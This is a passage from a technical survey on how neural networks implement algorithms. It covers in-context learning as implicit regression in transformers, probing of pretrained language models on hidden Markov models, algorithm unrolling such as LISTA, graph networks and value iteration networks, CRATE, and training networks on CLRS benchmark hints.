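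Akyürek and colleagues looked for such values with probes, which are small models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. The vector Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 of 16, and the least-squares weights around layer 12. That order fits the constructions, but gradient descent and ridge regression both need Xᵀy, so finding it doesn't show which one the network uses. The probes also had to be nonlinear to work well, whereas the constructions store these values linearly. Even a value that a probe can read may play no part in the network's prediction.

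### The variety of training tasks

The Bayesian account can be tested on new tasks. If it is correct, a model trained on only a few tasks should treat every prompt as coming from one of those tasks, like the model above trained only on slopes 1 and 3.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this with an eight-layer transformer in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained it on prompts that used only weight vectors from a fixed list, one per task, and then tested it on new ones. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like a Bayesian average over the list, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression, which works for any weight vector.

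The threshold for this change was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data for the same tasks made the model rely more on the list. Above it, more data brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the training prompts still contained only tasks from the list. A perfect Bayesian average over the list would have had a lower training loss, so the model generalized by not fully minimizing that loss. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. A Bayesian model with a broader prior would still fit the results, since ridge regression is such a model.

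The threshold number of tasks was higher for larger networks and lower with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that greater task diversity consistently moved transformers from memorizing to generalizing in other settings too, including a task about drawing balls from urns. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that diversity also speeds up training, because the network first learns what the tasks share and then learns their differences much faster.

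In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the two strategies to different circuits. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. A Markov chain moves among states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

The generalizing circuit is an induction head. Its first layer stores the previous state at each position. Its second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them. This works for any chain because all the information comes from the prompt.

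The memorizing circuit identifies the chain and then uses transition probabilities stored in the weights. The first layer encodes each pair of neighboring states, the second layer's attention averages the codes into a vector, and the last MLP combines this "task vector" with the current state. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the task vector's role by activation patching. When they inserted the vector from chain B into a sequence from chain A, the network's predictions followed chain B.

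Which circuit appears depends on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized them. Between about 94 and 7,000, it generalized first, then switched to memorizing. Above about 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect it to keep generalizing because it cannot reliably store them all. They estimated this upper threshold by extrapolating how long the switch took.

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. When Gibson and colleagues made the induction head form more slowly without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorizing easier by giving the network the chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. What the network can compute therefore does not alone determine which algorithm it learns.

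### Does this explain language models?

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but they tested only small networks trained on regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that such results show what transformers can do and reveal little about models trained on ordinary text. They make several objections:

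- Language models learn from text that rarely looks like a list of inputs and targets, while the small networks practiced exactly the task on which researchers tested them.
- The constructed output matrix contains η/N, so it would have to change with the number of examples, and it becomes infinite when there are none.
- In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the constructed key and query weights would be zero. The real weights are far less sparse.
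- The weights of GPT-J, another language model, kept changing during training while its in-context learning stayed about equally good. A single special set of weights can't explain that.

The first objection is the most serious. The sparsity objection is weaker because many sets of weights compute the same function. For instance, rotating the directions of the residual stream would make the zero weights nonzero without changing any prediction. The sparsity objection rules out a literal copy of the construction, but the model could still run the same algorithm.

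A gradient step adds up the contributions of all examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models often answer differently when the same examples are reordered. Shen and colleagues also tested this by giving LLaMA-7B eight labeled news articles in ten different orders, and found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to order.

This order dependence rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the whole set of examples. A method that takes one example at a time can depend on their order, and so can an imperfect implementation of a method that ignores order. Causal attention also gives later examples access to more of the prompt than earlier ones.

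Another difficulty is deciding what gradient descent would be training. Shen and colleagues directly tested an earlier claim that in-context learning amounts to implicit fine-tuning, by comparing it with fine-tuning all or part of the language model itself. Von Oswald and colleagues had instead proposed that gradient descent trains a small model that exists only in the activations and uses features computed by earlier layers. Even if such a model existed, in-context learning could differ from fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

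### Twelve language models on hidden Markov models

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained language models on a task with known algorithms and then intervened on their activations. The task is to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model. The model's state changes at random, as in an ordinary Markov chain, and each state emits symbols with certain probabilities. Only the symbols are visible, so a good prediction may require combining evidence from many earlier ones.

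Dai and colleagues tested 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, without fine-tuning. Every hidden Markov model had four states. They combined five levels of randomness in the transitions, five in the emissions, and alphabets of two, four or eight symbols to get 75 settings. For each setting, they generated 4,096 sequences and measured the language models' predictions after 4 to 4,096 symbols.

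In most settings, the language models approached the best possible predictions as the sequences got longer. Dai and colleagues compared them with four classes of algorithm that, like the language models, had to learn from the sequence alone:

- Linear n-gram methods learn a weight for each symbol at each of the last n positions and add up the weights.
- Nonlinear n-gram methods learn a separate weight for every combination of the last n symbols.
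- Spectral methods count single symbols, pairs and triples, and use the counts to build matrices that update an estimate of the hidden state.
- The Baum–Welch algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters of an entire hidden Markov model to fit the sequence.

No algorithm matched the language models in every setting and at every length. Of the four classes of algorithm, Dai and colleagues felt able to rule out only Baum–Welch, because it did well on short sequences while the language models improved gradually.

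Each of the three also has a transformer construction. For the n-gram methods, attention collects the last n symbols. A ReLU layer can then mark which combination is present, because each combination is an AND of n conditions. The best prediction from the last n symbols is a linear function of these marks, so the forward pass can learn it by gradient descent. The transformer's depth and the number of gradient steps it can run both grow with log n. For spectral methods, the depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

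Dai and colleagues also trained a small transformer on a single hidden Markov model with three states. One layer with one head was enough. It attended mainly to recent symbols, and its output weights almost exactly matched the best linear predictor for a window of eight symbols. But all the training data came from this one Markov model, so the network could store that model's parameters and didn't have to learn from the prompt.

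Dai and colleagues ran their main language-model tests on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. They reduced each layer's activations to their few most important directions and trained a linear probe to read the quantities that each algorithm would compute. They then used activation patching between pairs of sequences to test whether the model relies on these quantities. Sometimes they replaced the whole activation at one position, sometimes only its components along the important directions, and sometimes they made the smallest change that would make the probe's output match its output for the other sequence.

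They examined two settings in detail. In one, the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so a good predictor had to combine many observations. In the other, each symbol almost revealed the hidden state, so the latest symbol was nearly enough. In both settings, a probe could easily read the prediction of a bigram model, which uses only the latest symbol. Changing the representation of this prediction had almost no effect in the first setting, but in the second it steered the output nearly as well as changing the ideal estimate of the hidden state. The trained model apparently uses the bigram prediction only where the latest symbol is nearly enough.

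The probes also detected information that the model did not use at that point. In the noisy setting, they could decode the ideal estimate of the hidden state from the first three layers, but even replacing the entire activation there did not change the prediction as expected. This may be because later layers can still read the original sequence from other positions. The probes could also decode the estimate in OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, but no intervention worked at any layer.

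Changing the n-gram quantity had the strongest effect in both settings. In the noisy setting, the language model's predictions agreed with those of the linear n-gram method after 64 symbols, while the bigram and spectral methods still lagged behind after 4,096. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximations resembling gradient descent on a limited window of recent symbols, even where a longer memory would predict better.

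The evidence for the window is stronger than the evidence for gradient descent. Dai and colleagues changed the n-gram method's predicted scores for the next symbol and showed that the model's output depends on them. But these scores could come from another learning method, and the linear n-gram class includes ridge regression as well as two versions of gradient descent. The learned n-gram weights would be better evidence of the procedure. A probe could read these too, best in the early and late layers, but Dai and colleagues report no intervention on them. They also note that linear probes can miss information stored in other ways, and that sequences with at most eight symbols are far simpler than language.

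## What architecture does a given algorithm suggest?

Engineers can start from an algorithm known to solve a problem and build a network with the same structure. The algorithm's loop becomes a series of layers, one for each iteration. Its data structure determines which positions read from which, so if the algorithm works on a road map, each town in the network reads only from its neighbors. The update rule inside the loop becomes the formula for each layer, and training sets some of the formula's constants.

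Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, describe the general recipe. An algorithm repeats a step h that depends on parameters θ. The network applies h a fixed number of times, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters on examples. All layers can share parameters, or each layer can have its own. The designer also chooses how much to train, from a single number per layer to whole matrices.

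### Sparse coding and LISTA

Sparse coding describes a signal x, such as a patch of an image, as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary. The patterns are the columns of a matrix D, and the code z contains the amount of each pattern. The best code minimizes

½‖x − Dz‖² + α‖z‖₁

The second term adds up the absolute values of the entries of z, which favors codes with many zeros. A standard method for this problem is the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which alternates a gradient step on the first term with a shrinking step h:

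z ← h(z − (1/L) Dᵀ(Dz − x))

The function h moves every entry toward zero by θ = α/L and stops at zero. Two ReLU units can compute it, as ReLU(v − θ) − ReLU(−v − θ). The constant L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, so that the steps don't overshoot. Collecting the terms gives

z ← h(Wx + Sz), with W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L

This is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, which is the form of a neural network layer.

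For example, take the patterns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with α = 0.1 and L = 2. The input is the first pattern, and its best code is (0.9, 0). Starting from zero, ISTA produces (0.45, 0.35), then (0.535, 0.345), then about (0.58, 0.31). The patterns are similar, so the input activates both at first. The off-diagonal entries of S are −0.4, so the code's first entry gradually suppresses its second, which reaches zero only at the 21st iteration.

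Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept the form of this layer, fixed the number of repetitions, and trained W, S and the thresholds on inputs paired with their best codes, which a conventional algorithm had computed. They called the result Learned ISTA (LISTA). On image patches of 10 by 10 pixels with a dictionary of 400 patterns, LISTA had a squared error of 2.45 after one iteration and 1.62 after seven. FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA, had an error of 22 after one iteration. It needed 35 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA, or 18 with a dictionary of 100 patterns.

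LISTA can be this fast because it only has to work on inputs like those in its training data. In the small example, suppose every input is a multiple of one of the two patterns. Setting W to the inverse of D, S to zero and the threshold to 0.1 then gives the best code in one step. If the input is instead the sum of both patterns, the best code is about 0.944 for each pattern, but these settings give 0.9. Gregor and LeCun also warn that a trained network may not approach the best code if it runs for more steps than it did in training.

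The same approach was tried with coordinate descent, which changes one entry of the code at a time. With many iterations, networks trained from random matrices did worse than the original algorithm. Starting from the algorithm's own matrices helped significantly. Good weights existed, but training from a random start didn't find them.

Later designs trained fewer parameters. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) ties W and S together, much as ISTA does, without hurting performance. With suitable weights, the error then falls by at least a constant factor per layer. In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019), Ablin, Moreau and colleagues trained only one step size per layer. ISTA's usual step of 1/L is safe for every code, but a larger step is often safe too when only a few entries of the code are nonzero. Their network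 was competitive with more flexible ones when the solutions were sparse enough.

Unrolling also works for other algorithms. Monga and colleagues describe a network that reconstructs magnetic resonance images by unrolling ADMM, a method that splits an optimization problem into easier parts. The network matched the accuracy of conventional iterative methods with 10% less data, which means a shorter scan, and ran about 40 times faster.

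The order in which layers repeat also matters. If one iteration of an algorithm takes three layers, the network has to run all three before repeating any of them. The looped language model of Gao and colleagues runs each layer twice before moving to the next, which would execute the algorithm's steps in the wrong order. Yet in ordinary language-model training, this order overtook looping the whole model after about 1.2 trillion tokens, so the order that suits a known algorithm may not be the best one for learning from text.

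### Shortest paths and message passing

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a network of one-way roads. It repeats one update for every point v:

d(v) ← min over u of [d(u) + w(u, v)]

Here w(u, v) is the length of the road from u to v, or infinity if there is no such road. Setting w(v, v) to zero lets a point keep its current distance.

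Suppose there are roads from A to B (length 5), A to C (1), C to B (2), B to D (1) and C to D (6). Starting from A, the distances are:

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In the second round, B's distance falls to the length of the shorter route through C. This change reaches D's distance only in the third round, because each round passes distances along only one road. With n points and no negative lengths, n − 1 rounds are always enough.

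A graph neural network has the same structure. Every point, or node, has a vector h, and each layer updates all the vectors at once:

h(v) ← update(h(v), combine over u of message(h(u), h(v), w(u, v)))

Bellman–Ford is the special case in which the message is d(u) + w(u, v) and the combining operation is the minimum. The designer fixes the graph, the combining operation and the number of rounds. Training sets the message and update functions, which are usually small MLPs that all nodes share.

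The combining operation affects how much the MLPs have to learn. If it is the minimum, they only need to learn addition. Many graph networks use a sum instead, which can only approximate the minimum. For the distances 5 and 3, for example, −log(e⁻⁵ + e⁻³) ≈ 2.87, which is close to the minimum of 3. The MLPs then also have to learn something like the exponential and the logarithm.

The match extends to much of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller problems. Each round computes a subproblem's answer from the previous round's answers to all the subproblems, just as a layer computes a node's new vector from the old vectors of other nodes. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) says this connection made graph networks the central method for training networks to execute algorithms, the kind of task that the CLRS benchmark later collected.

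### Planning and convolution

Value iteration is a dynamic programming algorithm for choosing actions. The value V(s) of a state s is the total reward an agent can expect from there if it acts well, with later rewards counting less:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

R is the immediate reward for action a, P is the probability of reaching state s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If the moves are deterministic, γ is set to 1 instead, and every reward is the negative of a road's length, the update becomes Bellman–Ford with the signs reversed.

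On a grid, each action leads to nearby cells, and the same action has the same effect almost everywhere. The sum over next states in value iteration is therefore a convolution, which applies one small pattern of weights at every cell. In *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), Tamar, Wu and colleagues used this to build a planning module. The module uses a convolution to compute one map of values for each action, takes the maximum over the maps at each cell to get the new values, and repeats both steps a fixed number of times.

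For example, suppose a corridor has four cells, with a goal worth 10 at the right end, and γ = 0.9. The pattern for "move right" has a weight of 0.9 on the cell to the right. The values start at (0, 0, 0, 10) and become (0, 0, 9, 10), then (0, 8.1, 9, 10), then (7.29, 8.1, 9, 10). As in Bellman–Ford, each repetition carries information one step further, so a goal 30 steps away takes about 30 repetitions to affect a cell's value if the patterns cover only neighboring cells.

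The architecture fixes the grid, the local connections and the maximum. Training sets the convolution weights and a function that turns a picture of the map into rewards. A wall breaks the assumption that moves work the same way everywhere, but the network can represent it as a cell with a very negative reward. Nothing requires the trained weights to be probabilities or the trained reward map to contain true rewards, so the module may plan with other quantities.

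For problems without a grid, a graph network is the natural replacement. Li and Littman (2020) report in *Towards Sample Efficient Agents through Algorithmic Alignment* that a graph network solved such decision problems much better than unstructured networks did.

### Online regression and memory layers

Online regression learns from one example at a time. A sequence layer can use it as a memory, in the form of a matrix S that should turn each key k into its value v. After every token, a gradient step on the error ½‖Sk − v‖² gives

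S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff proposed in 1960 for training simple networks. In the sequence layer, it runs during the forward pass. The update rule is fixed, and training sets the maps that turn each token into a key, a value, a query and a step size β. The layer reads the memory by multiplying S by the query.

Linear attention can also implement a gradient step from zero, but it adds vkᵀ to the memory for each token regardless of what the memory already contains. If a key of length 1 first has the value 3 and later 7, linear attention returns 10 for that key, while the delta rule with β = 1 returns 7.

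The delta rule still has trouble with keys that overlap. Suppose the memory first stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and then 5 under (0.8, 0.6):

| Layer | Reads for (1, 0) | Reads for (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 7 | 7.4 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 5.08 | 5 |
| Least squares on both pairs | 3 | 5 |

The delta rule gets the latest pair right but damages the earlier one. *MesaNet* (2025), by a group that again included von Oswald, uses the least-squares solution instead. Its layer keeps two running sums, G = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, and answers a query q with

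output = G(H + Λ)⁻¹q

This is ridge regression on all the pairs so far, with Λ as the penalty. The layer solves (H + Λ)x = q with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess for x step by step, and then computes Gx. This avoids inverting a matrix at every token. Trained factors also shrink both sums over time, so older pairs count less. The better memory requires more computation, because each query needs several solver steps.

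The delta rule takes less compute, and because its update is linear in the memory S, training can use a parallel scan. The update multiplies the old memory by I − βkkᵀ. If β is allowed to reach 2, setting β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2 makes this matrix swap two entries, and a series of swaps can produce any permutation. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design in Kimi-K3, adds a forgetting factor to the delta rule.

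### Fewer examples

An MLP that reads a whole graph at once could also compute shortest paths. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) prove in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* that for any graph network, some MLP can represent every function that the graph network can. They argue that the graph network's advantage is in learning, because its modules need to learn only one simple update, which they apply everywhere, while the MLP has to learn the entire loop.

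Their theory of algorithmic alignment makes this argument precise. Suppose a network has n modules, and it computes the target function g exactly when the functions f₁, …, fₙ replace them. Let C(f, ε, δ) be the number of examples that a module needs to learn f with an error below ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The network aligns with g at level M if

n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ M

According to the theorem, M examples are then enough for the network to learn g, with ε and δ larger by at most constant factors. The theorem assumes that slightly different training inputs lead to slightly different learned functions, and that these functions don't greatly amplify errors in their inputs. It also assumes that the modules are trained one after another, with the correct result of each step as a label. This last assumption is strong, because training data normally include only the final answer.

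For the sum of squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, the upper bound on the number of examples needed is larger for an MLP than for a graph network by a factor that grows as ℓ². Since these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that the MLP needs that many more examples.

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks in the ordinary way on final answers. They first tuned every network until it fitted the training data perfectly, so that any difference on new inputs came from generalization.

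One task was to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of several treasures. An MLP got 9% right. Deep Sets, a network that processes each object separately and adds up the results, got 96%. Sorting the treasures by value first raised the MLP's accuracy to 100%, because the task then required only one subtraction. This is good evidence for the theory, since sorting changed only the difficulty of the remaining algorithm.

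Deep Sets did badly when the task required comparing pairs of objects. It reached 21% accuracy on finding the two treasures furthest apart, while graph networks reached more than 90%. On a variant of shortest paths with unknown costs, only graph networks with at least four rounds generalized well. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the accuracy of a four-round network by 23% and that of Deep Sets by 0.2%.

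Bellman–Ford would need seven rounds on these problems, but the network reached 94% accuracy with four rounds and 95% with seven. Xu and colleagues attribute the four-round result to an optimized version of the algorithm that needs fewer rounds. Their accuracy figures support the claim that a suitable structure makes learning easier, but they don't show which procedure the network learned. The theorem also covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't guarantee success on larger graphs.

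Xu and colleagues also designed a network to decide whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero, a problem that dynamic programming doesn't fit well. The network applies the same trained modules to every subset and takes the maximum of the results. It got 98% right, far more than the other networks. However, a network that copies an inefficient algorithm is inefficient too. For a list of 30 numbers, this one would have to check more than a billion subsets.

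### Does the trained network keep the algorithm?

The main objection to treating an unrolled network as its original algorithm is that training can make the same layers compute something different. The shortcut for sparse coding, for example, replaced gradient steps with a matrix inverse. *Learned iterative networks* (2025) concludes that such a network is "merely a choice of neural network architecture".

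*Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro, 2023) trained a ten-layer LISTA network to find sparse codes for small grayscale images, using codes from 10,000 iterations of ISTA as the targets. The final output was almost exactly right, but the distance to the best code hardly changed until the end, whereas ISTA makes progress throughout. The training loss measured only the last layer's output, so training did not reward progress in earlier layers.

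Hadou and colleagues then required each layer to reduce the average distance to the best code by at least 5%. The final accuracy was the same, but the network now approached the best code gradually and stayed closer to it when they added noise to the images. When they exempted the first layer, that layer moved away from the best code. The same architecture could therefore behave like a descent algorithm, but the usual training didn't produce weights that made it do so.

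The result doesn't hold for every unrolled network. In a second experiment, on filling in the missing center of a photograph, even the network without this requirement improved the picture layer by layer. *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* (2021) describes another favorable case, a LISTA-based network for microscopy. Its trained filters had shapes similar to the microscope's blur, which the original algorithm would use.

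A theorem also supports the template. Ablin and colleagues proved that if a LISTA network with tied weights converges to the best code as layers are added, its last layers must approach ISTA with trained step sizes. Late layers have to leave the best code unchanged for every input, and only weights proportional to the dictionary can do that. The matrix-inverse shortcut doesn't meet this condition because it gives the wrong code for mixtures of patterns. The theorem is compatible with the experiment because a ten-layer network trained on a limited set of images doesn't have to meet the condition. The theorem applies best to deep networks that have to be correct on all inputs.

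### A transformer derived from compression

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, applied unrolling to the transformer itself. They started from an objective for the token vectors Z and derived a network called CRATE, whose layers should improve this objective step by step:

maximize R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) is the coding rate, an estimate of how much information it takes to store the vectors to precision ε:

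R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ)

Here N is the number of tokens and d is the length of each vector. Rᶜ adds up the coding rates after projecting the vectors onto several low-dimensional subspaces U₁, …, U_K. The last term counts the nonzero entries. So good vectors are varied overall, compact within each subspace, and sparse.

Each layer first takes an approximate gradient step that should reduce Rᶜ. The gradient contains products between all pairs of projected tokens, and after some approximations it becomes attention with one head per subspace:

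head k = UₖᵀZ softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

The same projection serves as query, key and value. The layer then makes the vectors sparser with one ISTA step, which takes the place of the MLP:

Z ← ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

ReLU is enough because the code must be nonnegative. Both steps have a fixed form, but each layer learns its own subspaces and dictionary D. The training loss is ordinary image classification loss, which doesn't include the compression objective.

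On ImageNet, a standard image collection, a CRATE model with 22.8 million parameters reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a vision transformer of about the same size. The largest CRATE model, with 77.6 million parameters, reached 71.3%, slightly less than a vision transformer with 5.7 million. The derived design works, but in these tests more than tripling its parameters raised accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points.

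Yu and colleagues also measured compression and sparsity after every layer. Both improved through most of the trained network, and by more than they had before training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that both improve consistently from layer to layer.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a problem in the derivation. A single number z is enough to show it. Its coding rate is ½ log(1 + z²) if the constants are 1, and a gradient step with step size 1 gives

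z − z/(1 + z²) ≈ z − z + z³

For z = 0.5, the exact step gives 0.1, so the number shrinks as intended. CRATE's attention step leaves out the −z term and keeps the rest, which gives 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the number grows and its coding rate rises. Hu and colleagues confirmed this in a 12-layer network with only attention steps and random subspaces, where every layer increased the coding rate instead of reducing it.

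Hu and colleagues then tested complete CRATE models on two collections of small images, using a measure that combines all three terms of the objective, where lower is better. In untrained models, the measure fell through roughly the first nine layers and then rose, so a whole layer can improve the objective even though its attention step doesn't. They suspect that ReLU helps with the compression. Training raised the measure at almost every layer. They suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and that training restores information useful for classification.

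This doesn't necessarily conflict with the measurements by Yu and colleagues, because the two groups used different images and measured different things. Yu and colleagues tracked Rᶜ and sparsity separately and left out R(Z), which the full objective rewards. The vectors can become more compact and sparser while the full objective gets worse. Trained CRATE layers still show some of the intended behavior, but the evidence doesn't support saying that the trained network optimizes the full objective.

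The objective may still be useful in training, since Hu and colleagues improved classification accuracy by adding it to the loss. Other researchers have unrolled different algorithms. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026), for example, unrolls ADMM, which gives a network without MLPs.

### Algorithms and the designs they suggest

| Algorithm | Network design | Fixed by the designer | Set by training |
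|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative soft thresholding | LISTA: a linear map, then shrinkage | form and number of layers | matrices and thresholds, or only step sizes |
| Bellman–Ford and similar dynamic programming | message passing on a graph | graph, combining operation, rounds | message and update functions |
| Value iteration on a grid | convolution, then a maximum over actions | local connections, maximum, repetitions | reward map and convolution weights |
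| One gradient step on all examples | linear attention | sum over examples | keys, values, queries and output scale |
| Online gradient descent | delta-rule memory | update of the memory | keys, values, queries and step sizes |
| Ridge regression on all past tokens | MesaNet layer | running sums and linear solver | keys, values, queries, penalty and forgetting |
| Compression and sparse coding | CRATE: attention, then an ISTA step | form of both steps | subspaces and dictionary of each layer |
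| Combining a list in pairs | block looped about log n times | distances 1, 2, 4, … between positions | rule for combining two items |
| Exhaustive search over subsets | shared modules on every subset, then a maximum | list of subsets, maximum | test for a single subset |

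## Can a network be trained to follow an algorithm's steps?

A network whose architecture resembles an algorithm can still learn to compute something else, as LISTA did when it was trained only on its final output. One remedy is to train the network on the intermediate steps as well. A program can run the algorithm on any number of inputs and record its state after every step, and the network can then learn to reproduce those states.

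*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) presented this kind of training as a way to run classical algorithms on inputs they normally cannot take. For example, a shortest-path program needs an exact length for every road, but a network that has learned to find shortest paths could be part of a larger network that takes messy traffic data as input.

### Hints for breadth-first search

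Most of these networks have three parts. An encoder turns the input into vectors, one for each node of a graph. A processor, usually a graph neural network, repeatedly updates the vectors, using the same weights each time. A decoder turns the vectors into predictions.

Breadth-first search explores a graph outward from a starting node. In the format of Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, the output is a pointer from each node to the node from which the search reached it. The intermediate states are called hints. Here they consist of the pointers so far and a mark on every node reached. If a graph has the connections 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5, a search from node 1 gives these hints:

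| Step | Nodes reached | New pointers |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | every node points to itself |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 → 1, 3 → 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 → 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 → 4 |

Node 4 could point to node 2 or node 3, and the rule is to choose the lower number. Each row can be computed from the previous one with a single exchange between neighbors, so running the processor once per step can be enough.

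Training minimizes the error in the final output plus the errors in the hints at every step:

L = L(output) + Σₜ L(hints at step t)

The network takes its predicted hints as input at the next step. During training, Veličković and colleagues replaced these predictions with the correct hints half the time, which kept early mistakes from disrupting later steps. In testing, the network uses its own predictions throughout, though it is still given the correct number of steps.

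### Thirty algorithms, then and now

The benchmark covers 30 algorithms from *Introduction to Algorithms*, a textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose initials give it its name. They include sorting, searching, dynamic programming, and algorithms for graphs, strings and geometry. The standard training inputs have 16 nodes and the test inputs have 64. (In a sorting task, every number in the list is a node.)

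The larger inputs test whether a network has learned a rule that works at any size, and in 2022 most networks had not. A message-passing network averaged 96.6% on new inputs with 16 nodes but 51.0% on inputs with 64. The best of the five networks that Veličković and colleagues tested averaged 52.3% on the larger inputs.

Scores have risen a lot since then. A 2024 network called G-ForgetNet reached 82.9%, and Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) report 96.6% in *FloydNet*. FloydNet keeps a vector for every pair of nodes. To update the pair (i, k), it combines the vectors of (i, j) and (j, k) for every middle node j and uses attention to weight the results. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm combines distances in the same pattern to find the shortest paths between all pairs. The drawback is that the computation per layer grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

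| Algorithm | Best of five networks, 2022 | G-ForgetNet, 2024 | FloydNet, fixed training set | FloydNet, unlimited new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 13.4% | 74.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Insertion sort | 71.4% | 98.4% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 28.8% | 56.3% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching | 3.2% | 12.5% | 27.4% | 99.4% |
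| Maximum subarray | 65.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 86.2% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 72.0% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| Quickselect | 4.4% | 6.3% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| Average of all 30 | 52.3% (best single network) | 82.9% | 90.1% | 96.6% |

In 2022, the networks struggled with algorithms that take many steps (such as depth-first search), recursive algorithms (such as quickselect), and string matching. For string matching, much of the problem was a lack of data. New examples alone raised FloydNet's score from 27% to 99%.

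Quickselect, which finds the number of a given rank in an unsorted list, is still hard, and so are several dynamic programs. The difficulty comes from larger inputs, since FloydNet gets more than 98% right on quickselect and optimal search trees with 16 nodes. Each round of quickselect discards part of the list, and one wrong decision can discard the answer. The dynamic programs add up costs over stretches of the input. With 64 nodes, these sums can exceed any in training, and networks often learn arithmetic on real numbers only approximately. This probably explains part of the difficulty, though nobody has isolated its effect in FloydNet.

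These scores measure the accuracy of individual predictions, so a network can score well even when its answers as a whole are often wrong. On breadth-first search with 1,600 nodes, one older network got 98.5% of the pointers right, but it got every pointer right in 0.0% of the graphs.

### Do hints help?

Hints made FloydNet worse on most of the 30 algorithms. Its accuracy on binary search was 94.5% without hints and 24.7% with them. Hints helped with depth-first search, where accuracy rose from 75.1% to 100%, and with several dynamic programs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because predicting hints takes a lot of memory. The networks with hints therefore had only 8 layers, while the others had 32 to 80. FloydNet's average of 96.6% uses the better of the two results for each algorithm. Without hints, the average would be just under 95%.

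In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) argue that following a sequential algorithm can be a poor use of a parallel network. Insertion sort places one number at a time, but a graph network can compare all the numbers at once. When they trained a network to sort without hints, it had almost all of its final pointers in place after the first few steps.

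They improved such training by keeping the part of the network that predicts hints and feeds them back, but no longer grading its predictions. They also added a loss that rewards similar internal states for inputs that a sorting algorithm would treat alike, such as (3, 7, 5) and (10, 90, 40), whose numbers are in the same relative order. Their network scored 98.7% on sorting, compared with 95.2% for the best earlier method, which used hints.

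Hints can supply a similar constraint for single steps. Each step of bubble sort compares only two numbers, so changing the others should not affect that step. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to respect this constraint and improved results on larger inputs by up to a factor of three.

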